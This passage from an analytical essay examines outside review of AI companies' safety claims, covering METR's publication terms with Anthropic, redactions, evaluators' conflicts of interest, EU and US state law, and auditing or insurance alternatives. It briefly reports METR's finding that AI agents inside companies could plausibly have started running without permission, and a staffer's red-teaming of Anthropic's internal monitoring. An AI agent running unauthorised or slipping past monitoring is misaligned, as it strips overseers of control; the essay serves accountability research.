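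Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. But a client can matter a great deal to the people who serve it even when it provides little of their firm's revenue. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, and Andersen's Houston office still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, so it gains when they trust the model.

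### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon took a similar position. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

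Two days after that story, Anthropic announced terms that gave it no veto over METR's findings. METR had worked under several different sets of terms by then:

| METR's work | What a company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, May 2026 | Leave without the public knowing; redact or anonymise its own non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
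| Reviews of Anthropic's automated research, November | Redact any non-public information |
| Work inside Anthropic, from October | Require redactions in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls into them |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any participating company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so an outsider can't tell whether a fifth company did.

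Silent withdrawal would make an industry look safer than it is. If half of the companies that join such a study had a serious problem, and half of those left before publication, only a third of the remaining companies would have one.

METR also chose not to make some unflattering claims that it describes as neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It gives this as an example of how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work, so it was probably a little stricter with criticism than with praise, though a careful reviewer might leave out such claims anyway. METR also required relatively strong reasons before objecting to redactions.

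METR's decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies may have been a bigger drawback. Comparing several banks' estimates for the same loan revealed a bias that was hard to see at any one bank. Few other organisations have had access to four leading AI companies at once, so METR was unusually well placed to make such a comparison. A ban on working at two companies at the same time would make comparisons even harder.

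Anthropic didn't use its veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor edits but didn't change the conclusions. An unused veto can still influence reviewers, who know as they write that they will need permission to publish. It can't have influenced this review very strongly, though, because the review sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence.

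Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in November, but METR was free to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

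The explanation is plausible, because the evidence concerned how Anthropic makes its research faster. Publishing it might have added to the risk and hurt the company's business. But Anthropic could use the same argument to hide almost any evidence about automated research, and it both gains from secrecy and decides what to publish.

Anthropic's public report in August left out useful detail about how much AI was speeding up its research. The company wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true speed-up above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

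Anthropic could let a third party rule on disputed redactions, much as a judge may privately read a confidential document before deciding whether the other side can see it. It could also publish the redacted evidence a year later, when most of it would be less useful to competitors.

Reviewers can also keep a record of what a company changes in response to criticism. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's earlier section on automated research. The original version covered the report as METR first received it, and the other was updated for planned changes. METR recommended that people read the original. Such a record makes it harder for a company to take credit for a safety case that outsiders had to repair.

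### METR's ties to Anthropic

The bluntest criticism of METR's role is a blog post by Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges answers "No" and objects to METR's personal ties, size, funding and lack of authority. Gyges wrote the post in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

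Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the research institute RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also co-wrote, with three others, the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

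A reviewer's independence depends partly on its funding. METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it should be able to survive losing a $10 million donor.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units in which these companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges points out that the ones METR receives are worth a lot of money. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for some of them and weaken the objection.

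Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees could check a company with thousands. The company's size matters less if the reviewers can choose what to check at random. If a random sample of 100 claims contained no faults, they could be 95% confident that at most 3% of the company's claims were faulty, and for a large company that limit barely depends on how many claims it makes. But the reviewers must draw the sample themselves, and in the assessment published in November, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Random sampling is also a poor way to find one well-hidden danger. METR also does more targeted work. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

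METR's lack of authority may be the most serious objection, though Gyges treats it as the least important. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic has at least made the arrangement public, so ending it after a critical review would be embarrassing. METR has also harshly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, which suggests that friendship doesn't decide what it writes. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR found a major product too dangerous to keep selling.

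Anthropic says outside evaluators make its accountability easier to verify, but it doesn't claim that they relieve it of responsibility. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Weak rules on conflicts of interest

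The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published a standard for independent evaluation called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard misses several ordinary conflicts of interest. For example, its checklist covers evaluators who currently work for the company under review or a direct competitor, but not those who recently did or soon might.

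One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR's November report was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed this, but could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the pilot study, which covered OpenAI. METR's checklist for that study doesn't include his old job. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

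The prospect of a job at a company can affect how an evaluator judges it. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who went to work for a company they had rated tended to inflate its rating in their last months at the agency. Banning evaluators who have worked at an AI company would exclude many of the people who best understand such companies. Evaluators could instead disclose past jobs, and stop working on a company's review as soon as they begin job talks with it.

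AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November OpenAI announced that Goodfire would assess it from inside, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's stake would tempt an evaluator to be too harsh, which is less worrying for safety than the usual conflict of interest, but OpenAI might reasonably share less with such a reviewer.

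Donations can also make a reviewer less independent. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations came without restrictions, and Transluce doesn't let funders control what it publishes. But losing the Anthropic employees' donations would presumably hurt Transluce, and those donors gain if Anthropic does well. METR has a much stricter policy and bans such donations.

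### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in requiring outside tests. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The two main exceptions are for models that are similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, and for companies that have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

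Under the code, the company chooses its own evaluators. Their job is to test the model, which is narrower than reviewing the safety case. The company must send its own report on the model's risks to the EU's AI Office, so officials there are the ones who can check whether the argument is sound.

The European Commission has more power than any evaluator a company hires. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict its sale in the EU. It may still struggle to find experts who don't need the companies' goodwill. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

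California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much they involved outside evaluators. A company could apparently comply by reporting truthfully that it used none. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required independent audits every year.

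California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could deter strategic misreporting, but not motivated reasoning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and doesn't require an outside audit either. It does create an office to oversee large AI developers. The office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

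Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for the government, but companies decide whether to give it access before a launch, and it can't block the launch.

### Scoring the arrangements

The table scores the current arrangements on the five ingredients of accurate review described earlier. "Re-checking" here means that someone else repeats part of the reviewer's work.

| Arrangement | Company doesn't choose the reviewer | Pay doesn't depend on the company | Someone re-checks the review | Good access | Power to stop a launch |
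|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | No | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| METR's pilot with four companies | No | Mostly | No | Partly | No |
| Evaluators under the White House accord | No | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Outside evaluators under the EU code | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
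| UK AI Security Institute | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Hardly anyone re-checks the reviewers' work, although this would be fairly easy to change. Anthropic already has three outside evaluators, so it could ask one to repeat a random tenth of another's tests. The checks would deter leniency towards Anthropic only if both evaluators reported to someone other than the company.

Government review does best in the table, but the German bank supervisors also had access and power and still missed a large bias. Government supervisors can also be lenient. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that, among American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

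AI companies could pay into a shared fund, with an outside body assigning the reviewers, as in the Gujarat experiment. The companies would then pay for reviews without choosing the reviewers, at no cost to taxpayers. The American regulator of national banks similarly gets most of its money from fees that those banks have to pay. AI companies would have to be unable to switch to a more lenient body. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which moved it to a federal supervisor with a reputation for leniency. Congress voted to abolish that supervisor three years later.

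### Auditors, published evidence or insurers

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI auditing in January 2026. Auditors would get deep access to non-public information, verify what companies say about safety and security, and assess their systems and practices against standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the level to judge how much to trust an audit, which they can't do when told only that someone reviewed a safety case.

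Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies should publish their evidence about risk before anyone audits their claims. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but auditors of loss-of-control risk have no such rules yet. Their approval could therefore make a weak case look more certain than it is.

Publication also lets many people look for mistakes. If each of 50 expert readers has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault, and they read independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 92%. A single reviewer would have to be very good to match that. But readers can't check evidence that a company never collected, and publishing some evidence would help competitors or people planning attacks. Cotra's approach seems best for test results and methods, with auditors checking what has to stay secret. In November METR had to act as that kind of auditor for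 much of the evidence, so the public relied on its judgement more than METR thought ideal.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, prefers insurers to auditors hired by the AI company. An auditor who is too lenient still gets paid, while an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money when the harm occurs. An insurer can also charge companies with better safeguards less, which gives them a reason to improve.

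Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because no insurer could pay for all the damage. Suppose that an insurer covers $10 billion of the possible $1 trillion loss in the earlier example, in which the release is worth $1 billion:

```
fair premium = chance of disaster * $10 billion

chance of 1 in 1,000 (the limit for the world):    $10 million
chance of 1 in 10:                                 $1 billion
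```

At the highest risk the world should accept, insurance would cost only 1% of what the release is worth. The premium wouldn't deter the company until the chance of disaster reached one in ten. An insurer could refuse to cover a dangerous model, but that would stop a launch only if the law required insurance.

Insurers also learn about rare disasters as slowly as anyone else, and competition may push premiums that are already too low even lower. Insurance would probably work better for smaller and more frequent losses, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, because insurers would soon learn from claims that a premium was too low.
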